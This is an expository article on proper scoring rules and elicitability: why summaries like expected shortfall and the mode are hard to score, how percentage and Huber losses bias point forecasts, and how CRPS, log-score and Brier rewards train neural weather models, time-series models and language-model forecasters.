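The best reports for the delay are x = 40 and s = 3,160. Subtracting 40² from 3,160 gives the variance, 1,560. Because these two numbers can be converted into a mean and a variance and back, the scorer can ask for the mean and variance directly and do the conversion before applying the loss. *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts* (Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues, 2021) sets out this argument as a short proof. The coin toss is no longer a counterexample, because the two certain delays have different means.

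*Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, by Frongillo and Waggoner, calls the number of reports needed to draw out a summary its *elicitation complexity*, which is 2 for the variance. The paper also describes two ways of changing the problem so that one report is enough. If the scorer knows the mean m, the variance is the average of (y − m)², which squared error can draw out. If the scorer sees two independent outcomes from the same distribution, it can treat half their squared difference as the outcome, because this equals the variance on average. Neither method helps with an election or a construction project, which happens only once and whose mean nobody knows.

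### Expected shortfall

These results matter to banks because regulators want to know how large a bank's losses could be. *Value at risk* is the financial name for a quantile of the losses. *Expected shortfall*, also known as conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases beyond that quantile. For the construction delay, the worst half of the probability consists of 0.3 at 100 days and 0.2 at 20 days, so the expected shortfall at level 0.5 is (30 + 4) / 0.5 = 68 days.

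Gneiting showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable. An example modeled on his proof uses two projects. The first has a delay of 0 days with probability 0.5, and of 10 or 70 days with probability 0.25 each. The second has a delay of 30 or 40 days with equal probability. The worst half of outcomes averages 40 days for each project. If a coin toss decides between the projects, the worst half contains the 70-day outcome, the 40-day outcome and part of the 30-day outcome, and it averages 45 days. Gneiting thought the lack of a suitable loss might explain why so few researchers had evaluated forecasts of expected shortfall.

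A few years later, Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the matching quantile. Mathematicians already knew that the variance is elicitable together with the mean, but that result relied on converting the pair into two means. Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash had conjectured that a non-elicitable summary could be part of an elicitable pair only through such a conversion, and the new proof refuted their conjecture.

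The construction uses the fact that expected shortfall, like the variance, is the smallest expected value of a loss, a connection that *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) draws out. Let q be the reported quantile and define

L = q + (amount by which y exceeds q, or zero) / (1 − α)

L is the quantile loss, rescaled, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. Its expected value is smallest when q is the α-quantile, and that minimum is the expected shortfall. For quantities that are always positive, the scorer can ask for a second number e and use the loss ln e + L/e. For any positive e, reporting the true quantile minimizes the expected loss. The best e is then the average of L, which is the expected shortfall. For the delay at level 0.5, the best pair is a quantile of 20 and a shortfall of 68.

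Frongillo and Waggoner say that researchers welcome these results because regulators can use them to check whether banks hold enough capital. Comparing banks still requires both numbers, because no loss can fairly rank two banks that report only their expected shortfalls.

### The mode

When the outcome has a limited number of possible values, a reward for an exact hit makes the most probable value the best report. For a continuous quantity, such as temperature measured to unlimited precision, an exact hit has probability zero, so the scorer has to allow some tolerance. The best report is then the midpoint of whichever interval of the permitted width contains the most probability.

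Rewarding near hits can change the best report a lot. If the forecaster earns a reward for coming within five days of the actual delay, the best report is 15 days, which earns the reward if the delay is either 10 or 20 days, a combined probability of 0.7. Gneiting mentions a proposal from survival analysis to count a predicted lifetime as accurate if it is within a factor of two of the truth. Under that rule, any report from 10 to 20 days would be accurate with probability 0.7.

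As the tolerance shrinks, the best report approaches the mode, but no loss has the mode itself as its target. Gneiting left this question open in 2010, and Claudio Heinrich settled it in 2014 for general continuous distributions. The proof uses distributions with a high, narrow peak that contains almost no probability. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves the same result for smooth distributions with only one peak, which addresses the possible objection that such narrow peaks hardly matter in practice.

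Their proof starts from a nearly flat distribution. Adding a slight bump can put the mode anywhere in the flat range while hardly changing the expected loss of any report. So any two reports in that range must have the same average loss over it, and because this holds for every range, the loss can't depend on the report at all. Yet the mode passes Osband's coin toss test, because mixing two distributions with the same peak leaves the peak where it was. The test can therefore rule a summary out, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a suitable loss exists. In 2014, Ingo Steinwart and colleagues showed that passing is enough, under mild conditions, for summaries that change smoothly with the distribution.

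### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

The asset value in Gneiting's simulation, where the pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error, is the square of a normally distributed number with a mean of zero. Each day, the variance of that number is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value. The asset is worth little on most days and a lot on a few, and its long-run average value is 1.

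The simulation has three forecasters. The statistician reports the true mean, the optimist always reports 5, and the pessimist always reports 0.05. Gneiting scored all three with four losses, including percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error, which divides it by the forecast. He then added a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows, also knows the loss in advance, and gives the best report for it.

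| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | **5.07** | **0.86** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

Among the first three, the pessimist has the lowest absolute and percentage errors, the optimist has the lowest relative error, and the statistician has the lowest squared error. Forecasting almost zero every day gives an average absolute error of about 1 because the asset is worth 1 on average. The statistician's means do no better on this measure because they lie far above the typical value, so the absolute errors alone don't show that knowing the process is worthless.

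Once Mr. Bayes knows which loss will be used, the same knowledge lets him score well under each one. He reports the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, 2.366 times the mean for relative error and practically zero for percentage error. Gneiting advised that forecasting contests let each participant submit several numbers if they use several losses with different targets.

### The downward pull of percentage error

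The enormous percentage errors in the table come from days when the asset was worth almost nothing, so even a small error was thousands of times the outcome. When the quantity being forecast is positive, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage, so a cautious forecaster aims low.

Gneiting shows that if a scorer multiplies a loss by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is the same summary as before, but computed after multiplying each outcome's probability by that weight. Percentage error is absolute error with weight 1/y, where y is the outcome, so its best report is the median after dividing each probability by y. For the delay, 10, 20 and 100 days then have weights of 0.04, 0.015 and 0.003. The best report is 10 days, because it has more than two thirds of the total weight. Relative error, which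 divides by the forecast instead of the outcome, has the same best report as absolute error with weight y. The weights become 4, 6 and 30, so the best report is 100 days.

Squaring the percentage error doesn't remove the bias. The best report is then the mean of 1/y divided by the mean of 1/y², which is about 12 days, while the mean of y is 40 days.

This matters because many businesses use percentage error, which they like because they can compare it across products of different sizes. Gneiting collected three surveys of forecasting practice from 1995 to 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error and no more than 10% used squared error. He also describes the US Census Bureau's plans to judge its population estimates by both root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. These measures have different targets, so the Bureau's staff couldn't design estimates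 that were best for both.

### Huber loss

Some users dislike both the mean's sensitivity to extremes and the median's indifference to them. Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, combines squared error for small errors with absolute error for large ones. With a cut-off a,

loss = ½(x − y)² if the error is at most a

loss = a × |x − y| − ½a² if the error is larger

Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology came to use Huber loss. The Bureau asked its forecasters for the next day's maximum temperature without saying which summary it wanted. The team comparing human and automated forecasts had to choose a loss that suited the general public. It decided that five errors of 1°C were better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and that an error of 9°C and a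 perfect forecast were better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error violates the first preference. Squared error violates the second, because the mean squared error is 40.5 for the preferred pair and 40 for the other. Huber loss with a cut-off of 3°C satisfies both.

The slope of the Huber loss is the error, capped at the cut-off a in either direction, so the best report is the point where the capped errors average to zero. Taggart describes this target as an intermediary between the median and the mean. It approaches the median as the cut-off shrinks and the mean as the cut-off grows. For the delay, a cut-off of 30 days gives a best report of 27.1, and any cut-off of 60 or more gives the mean, 40. With a cut-off of 30, the best report would still be 27.1 if the long delay were 1,000 days instead of 100.

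However, the target doesn't always fall between the median and the mean. A cut-off of 10 days gives 18.6, slightly below the median of 20. So a forecaster who trains on Huber loss reports a summary that few readers would recognize, and its value depends on a cut-off they may not know.

### What people report when nobody names a summary

Economists who forecast growth and inflation often get the same vague request as the Bureau's forecasters. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (2009), Engelberg, Manski and Williams used a US survey that asks economists for both a single prediction and the probabilities of various ranges. This let them compare each economist's prediction with the same person's distribution.

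Most of the point predictions were close to the center of the distribution, so it usually made little difference whether a forecaster had the mean, the median or the mode in mind. The predictions that differed tended to be more favorable about the economy than any of the three. Some forecasters may have been minimizing a lopsided loss of their own, which would have led them to report a quantile away from the center. But a favorable view means high growth and low inflation, so the loss would have to be lopsided in opposite directions for the two quantities. Optimism in the point predictions would produce the same pattern, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

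Engelberg and colleagues could detect the tilt only because the survey also collected probabilities. A reader with only the single predictions couldn't tell whether a forecaster expected a stronger economy or had given a prediction more optimistic than their own probabilities.

### CRPS: a loss for the whole distribution

A forecaster who reports every quantile has reported the whole distribution. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which James Matheson and Robert Winkler proposed in 1976, scores such a report as twice the average quantile loss over all levels α between 0 and 1. The doubling makes the CRPS equal to absolute error when the forecaster puts all the probability on one number. The score is therefore in the units of the outcome, here days, and we can use it to compare a full distribution with a single-number forecast.

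A second formula gives exactly the same score:

CRPS = (average distance from a random draw from the forecast to the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two independent draws from the forecast)

For the honest forecast of the delay, a draw from the forecast and the outcome are 38.4 days apart on average, because they come from the same distribution. Two draws from the forecast are also 38.4 days apart on average, and the CRPS subtracts half of that distance, so the expected CRPS is 38.4 − 19.2 = 19.2. A forecast that gives only the median, 20 days, has no spread to subtract, and its expected CRPS is 28.

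The score needs both terms. If it were only the first distance, reporting the distribution the forecaster believes would give an expected loss of 38.4, and reporting only the median would give 28, so the forecaster would do best to report no uncertainty. Subtracting exactly half the spread removes this incentive and makes the score strictly proper.

A third way of calculating CRPS shows why. For every number of days x, the forecast implies a probability that the delay will last at most x days, and that probability can be given a Brier score. CRPS is the integral of these scores over all x. Between 10 and 20 days, the honest probability is 0.4, so the average Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 per day, or 2.4 in total. Between 20 and 100 days, the honest probability is 0.7, so the average is 0.21 per day, or 16.8 in total. These add up to 19.2 again. Since the honest probability has the lowest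 average Brier score at every x, the honest distribution is the best report overall.

The same calculation shows how much overconfidence worsens the expected score. If the forecaster shifts probability from the long delay to the short one and reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reported probability of finishing within x days is too high by 0.2 for every x from 10 to 100. This adds 0.2² × 90 = 3.6 days to the expected score, raising it to 22.8.

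CRPS also penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. If a delay lasts 100 days, a forecaster who was certain of 90 days gets a CRPS of 10, while one who was certain of 10 days gets 90. The log score would be infinitely bad for both. This property has made CRPS a common choice for rainfall and temperature forecasts, and researchers have since used it to train neural networks and to reward language models that forecast numbers.

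## From the 1990s: neural networks learn the average, the quantiles or the distribution

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable parameters, flexible enough to fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs. With enough data, its output comes close to the one that minimizes its expected loss, even where that output is useless. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) demonstrated this problem with a simulated robot arm.

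### Two correct answers and a wrong average

The arm has two segments, 0.8 and 0.2 units long, and moves in a plane. Simple geometry gives the position of the hand from the angles of the two joints. A controller has to do the reverse and find the angles that bring the hand to a chosen position. Many positions have two correct answers because the elbow can bend either way. Bishop generated 1,000 random pairs of angles, calculated the hand positions, and trained a network on squared error to predict the angles from the position.

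Where the elbow can bend either way to reach the target, both bends are equally common in the data, so their mean is a straight arm. If each correct answer bends the elbow by 60 degrees, the target is 0.917 units from the shoulder, but a straight arm reaches 1 unit and overshoots. Over the whole test, the squared-error network missed its targets by 0.058 units (root mean square).

Bishop's alternative, the *mixture density network*, outputs a distribution that is a weighted sum of several bell curves. The network computes each curve's center, width and weight from the input. The loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the observed outcome, which is the log score for a continuous quantity. With two curves, the network can center one on each bend of the elbow. Taking the center of the curve with the larger weight as the answer reduced the miss to 0.005 units.

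Squared error is a special case of this loss. If the network can report only a single bell curve for each input, always of the same width, the log loss is the squared error divided by a constant, plus another constant, so minimizing one also minimizes the other.

The user of a trained mixture density network can choose which summary to report. They can take the weighted average of the centers to get the mean, calculate the variance, or pick the most probable branch, as the robot arm requires. A network trained on squared error estimates only that mean, and the user can't recover the two bends from their average.

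### Why weather maps go smooth

On a weather map, the averaging looks like blur. Suppose a storm will strike one of five neighboring grid cells, all equally likely, with winds of 50 knots in that cell and calm in the others. The map with the lowest expected squared error shows 10 knots in all five cells. Its squared errors add up to 40² + 4 × 10² = 2,000. A map with a full-strength storm in one cell chosen at random has an expected total of 4,000, because a misplaced storm adds error both where the map shows it and where it strikes. At longer lead times, the storm could reach more cells, so the map with the lowest expected squared error becomes flatter.

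*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) says that spatial smoothing plagues models that give a single forecast. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts compared versions of a machine-learning weather model. Extra training on chains of several forecast steps made the predicted storm tracks much more accurate, but the predicted storms were far too weak. Extra training on single steps kept most of the gain in track accuracy with a much smaller intensity bias. Averaging would produce this pattern, because the storm's position becomes uncertain over several steps, and a loss that rewards predicting the average then favors a weaker storm.

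The training data, as well as smoothing, may make forecast storms too weak. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent tendency of AI weather models to underestimate storm strength. Alet and colleagues attribute part of it to the training data, which describe the atmosphere on a grid with cells about 28 km wide. This is too coarse to contain a cyclone's peak winds, so even a model that reproduced the data perfectly would forecast weak storms.

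### Training on two forecasts at a time

Alet and colleagues' model, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, produces an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts for the same period. The network takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere and a list of random numbers, and computes the state six hours later. It repeats this step, using its own output as input, to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Each new set of random numbers gives another possible future.

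The training loss is a version of the CRPS that needs only two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each outcome y:

loss = ½ × (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ × |x₁ − x₂|

This is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The two forecasts are independent draws from the same distribution, so they often fall on the same side of the outcome. A wide spread then makes both miss by a lot, which is why the network can't do well by spreading its forecasts as widely as possible. If it could always pair a very low forecast with a very high one, it would score zero every time and learn nothing.

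Statisticians call this version the *fair* CRPS because of the second ½. Treating the two forecasts as the complete distribution would give ¼ instead, since half of all random pairs drawn from it would match a forecast with itself. With ¼, an honest forecaster could do better by hiding all uncertainty. In the construction delay example, two honest draws would have an expected loss of 28.8, while two copies of the median would have 28. With ½, the honest draws score 19.2 on average, the same as the full distribution.

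The model computes the CRPS separately for each place and variable, so the loss depends on the distribution at each point but not on how the points vary together. In the five-cell example, the correct forecast for each cell is a 20% chance of 50 knots. An ensemble can match this if each member contains one storm in a random cell, or if every cell is drawn separately, in which case a third of the members would have no storm and a quarter would have two or more. Both ensembles have the same expected loss. Alet and colleagues get coherent storms by designing the network so that one list of 32 random numbers affects the calculation for the whole globe, and a new draw changes the entire map. They also train on maps of storm positions and strengths taken from a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones.

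For storms in 2023 and 2024, the average of the ensemble's tracks was 230 km off after five days, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and 335 km for GenCast, DeepMind's earlier AI ensemble. To check the spread, Alet and colleagues divide the typical distance of the members from their mean by the typical error of that mean. A ratio of 1 means that the ensemble has the right amount of uncertainty on average. The ratio was close to 1 for tracks at most lead times. For wind speed it was somewhat below 1, so the ensemble was slightly overconfident, but the ratio was much closer to 1 than in the other two ensembles.

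These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because GenCast was already a generative ensemble and the newer model is larger and has the cyclone database. They do show that a network trained on the CRPS can keep a realistic spread without losing accuracy. A user still has to choose which summary of the ensemble to report. Alet and colleagues measured absolute error, for which the ensemble's median is the best report, but reported the mean and noted the mismatch.

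The number of ensemble members also matters, because 50 members can't distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from no chance. For users whose precautions cost a thousandth of the possible damage, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was more valuable than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

Google announced its current system, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026 for use in Search, Gemini and Maps (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). Of Google's earlier models, WeatherNext Graph gives a single forecast, and WeatherNext Gen builds an ensemble by diffusion, a method that refines random noise into a forecast over many steps. WeatherNext 2 uses the same kind of network as the cyclone model. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that DeepMind's forecasts of hurricane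 tracks were the most accurate in the 2026 season up to early September, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's.

### When the model can't represent the truth

As with yes-or-no events, the choice of proper score affects which errors a model makes when it can't represent the true distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that training on the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than training on the log score.

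The log score and the CRPS can favor very different forecasts. Suppose a model's wind forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s on 90% of days and 5 m/s on the rest. The model can't tell the two kinds of day apart, and it can report only a single bell curve centered on zero. A standard deviation of 1.84 m/s gives the best expected log score, and 1.17 m/s gives the best expected CRPS. Errors larger than 5 m/s in either direction occur 3.2% of the time, but the log-score curve gives them a probability of 0.7% and the CRPS curve 0.002%. The curves differ because the log score worsens sharply when something happens that the forecast gave a tiny probability, whereas the CRPS grows only with the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

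Wessel and colleagues found that the problem persisted for extreme winds in the UK even with more flexible models. They tested simple parametric formulas, neural networks that output a distribution's parameters, and generative networks, and none gave calibrated forecasts for these winds. Adding a penalty to the loss for miscalibration in the extremes improved those forecasts but made the forecasts for ordinary days worse. Training with a proper score alone therefore didn't guarantee calibrated probabilities for the most damaging events, probably because so few training cases were extreme.

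### Nine quantiles in place of a curve

Businesses forecast quantities such as website traffic and computer load with *time series foundation models*, which train on many different series and then forecast new ones. The first version of Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, used a mixture of Student's t distributions, which are bell-like curves with heavier tails. Like Bishop's network, it trained on the log score. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report in *Toto 2.0* that they dropped the mixture because it became numerically unstable as they scaled up the model, and diverged when predictions approached zero.

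Toto 2.0 instead reports nine quantiles for each future time step, from 10% to 90%, and trains on the average of their quantile losses. The slope of this loss stays between −1 and 1 whatever the outcome, so no single case can disrupt training. But the slope depends only on the direction of an error, so a forecast that is too low by 1 leads to the same adjustment as one that is too low by 100. Khwaja and colleagues argue that the standard training algorithm, AdamW, works less well with such slopes, and they switched to NorMuon for most of the network.

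Another reason quantiles suit Toto 2.0 is that the model compresses large values roughly logarithmically before forecasting and converts the results back afterwards. A quantile remains correct after that conversion, unlike a mean, which came out as 24.6 days instead of 40 in the delay example.

Because the network computes the nine numbers side by side, they can come out in the wrong order, which is called *quantile crossing*. For example, the network might report an 80% quantile of 52 and a 90% quantile of 50, which no distribution can have. Each loss concerns only its own level, so small errors in the fit can make quantiles cross where they lie close together. Toto 2.0 sorts the nine numbers before giving the forecast. If any have crossed, sorting lowers the total loss whatever the outcome, because swapping two crossed quantiles reduces their combined loss by the gap between their levels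 times the gap between their values, here 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Nine quantiles still don't describe the full distribution. A 5% risk of a catastrophic overload doesn't show up in them, because the loss includes no quantile above the 90% level. They also describe each hour separately, so a user can't derive the distribution of a whole day's traffic from them. For very long forecasts, Toto 2.0 can work in blocks, treating the median forecast for one block as observed data when it forecasts the next. The spread of the later blocks then omits the uncertainty about the earlier ones. WeatherNext Cyclones avoids this by continuing each ensemble member from its own previous step.

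### Numbers written one digit at a time

Language models can report a complete distribution without any special output. They write a number as a series of *tokens*, here single digits, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The construction delay, for example, is written as 010, 020 or 100. A model that has learned the true distribution gives the first digit 0 a probability of 0.7. After that 0, it gives the digit 1 a probability of 4/7 and the digit 2 a probability of 3/7. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10 days its correct probability of 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4.

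The usual training loss for language models is minus the logarithm of the probability of each correct token, added up over the text. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total over a number's tokens is the log score of the whole number, as Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*. This score is strictly proper, so a model trained this way on a record of outcomes should produce samples that spread like the outcomes, provided the program draws each digit with the model's own probabilities. If a model has only learned to continue text, its samples should instead spread like the numbers people write.

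The user can then average many samples to estimate the mean, 40 days, or take the middle sample to estimate the median, 20 days. A single sample is a poor estimate of either. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable digit at each step, doesn't reliably give any standard summary of the distribution. For example, if the three delays had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, greedy decoding would choose 0 as the first digit, because 0 has probability 0.6, and would miss 100, the most probable delay.

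Yan and colleagues compute quantiles without sampling. To find the median delay, they start from the level 0.5. The first digit 0 covers 0.7 of the probability, which is more than 0.5, so the median begins with 0. Within that branch, the level becomes 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The second digit 1 covers only 0.57, which is less than 0.71, so the second digit must be 2, and the median is 020.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, estimated the mean, median and quantiles of a language model's forecasts before it generated any digits. They drew 100 forecasts from Llama-2-7B for each of many artificial time series, then trained small networks to predict the statistics of those forecasts from the model's internal activations. For series between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the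 median, compared with 0.015 for the greedy answer. Because the networks were trained to match the model's own forecasts, accurate predictions would reproduce any overconfidence in them.

### Exact likelihood against CRPS

Since the CRPS rewards probability placed close to the observed value and the log score doesn't, one might expect training with the CRPS to produce better numerical forecasts, at least when the CRPS is also used to evaluate them.

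Yan and colleagues compared training on the log score with training on the CRPS, using the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and an artificial task whose true distribution was a known mixture of two bell curves that changed with the input. They gave both versions the same number of updates and chose the final version of each by its CRPS on separate data. Training on the log score gave a test CRPS of 0.2165, and training on the CRPS gave 0.2197, about 1.5% worse.

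The difference comes from how well each score guides the model to the true distribution. The log score used every digit of each outcome. The CRPS compares the forecast with the outcome at 9,999 thresholds, but training sampled only two of them each time to save computation, which made the updates noisier. The small gap removes the main reason for preferring the CRPS with this kind of model, though it doesn't prove that the log score is better in general.

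The larger gains in the same paper came from treating incomplete records correctly. If a project is still unfinished when its record ends at 50 days, the delay is longer than 50, so the label "50" is wrong. Yan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all delays above 50 and train on the logarithm of the sum. In a version of the artificial task where only 10% of the labels were exact, the error in the recovered distribution (in thousandths) was 7.0 with this method and 15.9 when they discarded the incomplete records. It was 29.2 when they replaced each incomplete record with a single representative number, because this trained the model on the distribution of the replacements.

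### Labels that are already summaries

The same problem appears when each case comes with several outcomes. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) train language models to predict 99 quantiles from a text, such as the range of prices for an Airbnb listing or of waiting times for an answer on Stack Overflow. Their model has a special token for each quantile and reads similar examples with their outcomes. On the Airbnb data, adding the tokens to an 8-billion-parameter model roughly halved the width of its 90% intervals, but its skill measured by the CRPS fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.47, so the forecasts weren't better overall.

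A common shortcut is to reduce the outcomes for each text to their median and train every quantile on that one number. Zhu and colleagues show that the model then learns how the median varies rather than how the outcomes vary. Suppose each text describes a type of building project with 25 recorded delays, drawn from the distribution in the delay example. The median of the 25 is 100 days only about 2% of the time, although 30% of the delays are that long. A model trained on those medians would report a 90% quantile of 20 days, but the correct value is 100.

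Using the quantile loss on each text's observed quantiles is a subtler mistake. An observed 90% quantile is an estimate, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The quantile loss at 0.9 makes the model report a number that 90% of those estimates fall below, which is too high. At 0.1, it makes the model report a number that is too low. The bias shrinks with more outcomes per text. Absolute error is a better loss because it makes the model report the median of the estimates, which is close to the true quantile when there are many outcomes. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, absolute error did best overall and training on the median label did worst.

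## From 2025: language models rewarded on yes-or-no questions

A language model can learn a distribution of delays or prices from a record of past outcomes. Questions about politics or business mostly require finding and weighing the relevant news, and from 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning to train models to do this too. These models read, reason in text and state the probability that an event will happen. The reward is a proper score that compares this probability with the outcome.

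### The training loop

Each training case starts with a question whose answer is already known. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration would announce an end to or suspension of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The forecast date is January 15, and the model sees only news from up to that day. It writes eight rollouts, each with its own reasoning and a final probability. A separate program, which never sees the forecasts, takes the answer from articles published later. The training algorithm scores the eight probabilities against that answer, updates the model according to their advantages and moves on to other questions. The set-up comes from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), which points out that the answers to such questions become available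 simply as time passes.

The loop teaches forecasting only if the model can't find out the answer. The events must come after the model's training data, and a news search must not return articles published after the forecast date. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used another language model to check their test questions for articles with wrong dates. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If someone collects resolved questions in June, "Will it happen before the end of the year?" can be among them only if the event has already happened, so the answer is always yes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed when they collected them. They also trained on each question just once, so that the model couldn't memorize the outcomes.

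### What a single yes or no can teach

The recorded outcome is always 0 or 1, so how can a model learn to say 30%? Suppose three rollouts report 10%, 30% and 50% on a question where the evidence supports 30%. With minus the Brier score as the reward, their advantages are:

| Report | Advantage if the event happens | if it doesn't | Average, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.293 | 0.107 | −0.013 |
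| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.027 | **0.027** |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | −0.133 | −0.013 |

Over many questions that look alike to the model, only the honest report becomes more likely on average, although, as in the construction delay example, it isn't the best report for any single outcome.

Yes-or-no outcomes are noisy, which makes small errors in a probability hard to detect. For events with a 30% chance, it takes about 84 questions before the average Brier score of someone who says 30% beats that of someone who says 50% by twice the standard error. If the second person says 40%, it takes 336 questions, and if they say 35%, it takes 1,344. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed, so we should expect training to correct large and common mistakes first, such as saying "yes" too often, and small ones much later or not at all.

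Reusing an outcome to score forecasts made on different dates yields more training examples. In the training data for AlphaBet, the searching agent described earlier, 1,028 events supply 3,965 forecasts. Ye and colleagues show that this is valid because the shared outcome scores each forecast correctly on average, given the news available on that date, and averages can be added whether or not the outcomes are independent. However, the scores for one event tend to rise and fall together, so forecasts of one event on four dates supply less evidence than forecasts of four separate events.

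### Results on news questions

In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They then added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.215 on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The trained model scored 0.190 when they combined seven of its answers to each question. OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

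Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies when the forecasts are sorted into ten groups by stated probability. It fell from 0.089 to 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1 and 0.043 for the market.

Part of the lead over o1 may come from combining seven answers, because that helps even without training. In the 2026 comparison of scoring rules, the median of five answers from an untrained model had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.186 for its individual answers. In a simulation where each model bet one share against the market price on every test question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. With this many bets, luck could easily explain the $13 difference, but probably not the whole $52. The trained model's forecasts may therefore have contained information that the prices didn't reflect, even though the prices were much more accurate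 overall.

Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. Research agents collected the evidence beforehand. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, with a weight for each, and a tool calculated the probability that it would happen before the deadline.

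The test was a forecasting tournament from the second quarter of 2025, scored with the log score on a scale where saying 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the models without this training. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Someone who gave every event an 18.8% chance, the rate of "yes" answers in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

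Training added 7 points when the model had the research and the scenario tool, but only 3 when it had neither. Without them, the trained model never reached the score of the untrained model that had them, so using evidence better didn't make up for the missing evidence.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

Both Mantic and Turtel and colleagues collected the evidence before training, so the reward could only improve how the model used it. AlphaBet does its own searching, so its forecasts can go wrong because it misses articles that were available on the forecast date or because it misjudges what the articles it finds imply. Ye and colleagues call the resulting losses the *information gap* and the *reporting gap*.

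Suppose the articles the agent has found support a 60% chance. In half of these cases, someone who had read the whole archive would say 90%, and in the other half 30%. An honest report of 60% differs from that reader's forecast by 0.3 either way, so under the Brier score the information gap is 0.3² = 0.09. If the agent says 70% instead, it adds a reporting gap of 0.1² = 0.01. Even the reader of the whole archive would have an expected Brier score of 0.15, because chances of 90% and 30% still leave the outcome uncertain. The agent's expected score when it says 70% is therefore 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.25.

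Ye and colleagues prove that the gaps add up like this for any strictly proper score, as long as no information about the outcome leaks in. The score therefore rewards the agent for finding better evidence as well as for reporting honestly.

They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and tested it on 230 events from March to May 2026. Many of the questions had several possible answers, so they used Brier's original score, which runs from 0 to 2. Training reduced the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of questions on which its top answer was right from 41.6% to 50.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model with the same tools, scored 0.624. Training also reduced GLM-4.5-Air's score on a second set of questions, FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.528.

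To find out which gap had shrunk, they saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and had both versions forecast from each set without searching:

| Who reads | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained model | 0.642 | **0.628** | 0.765 |

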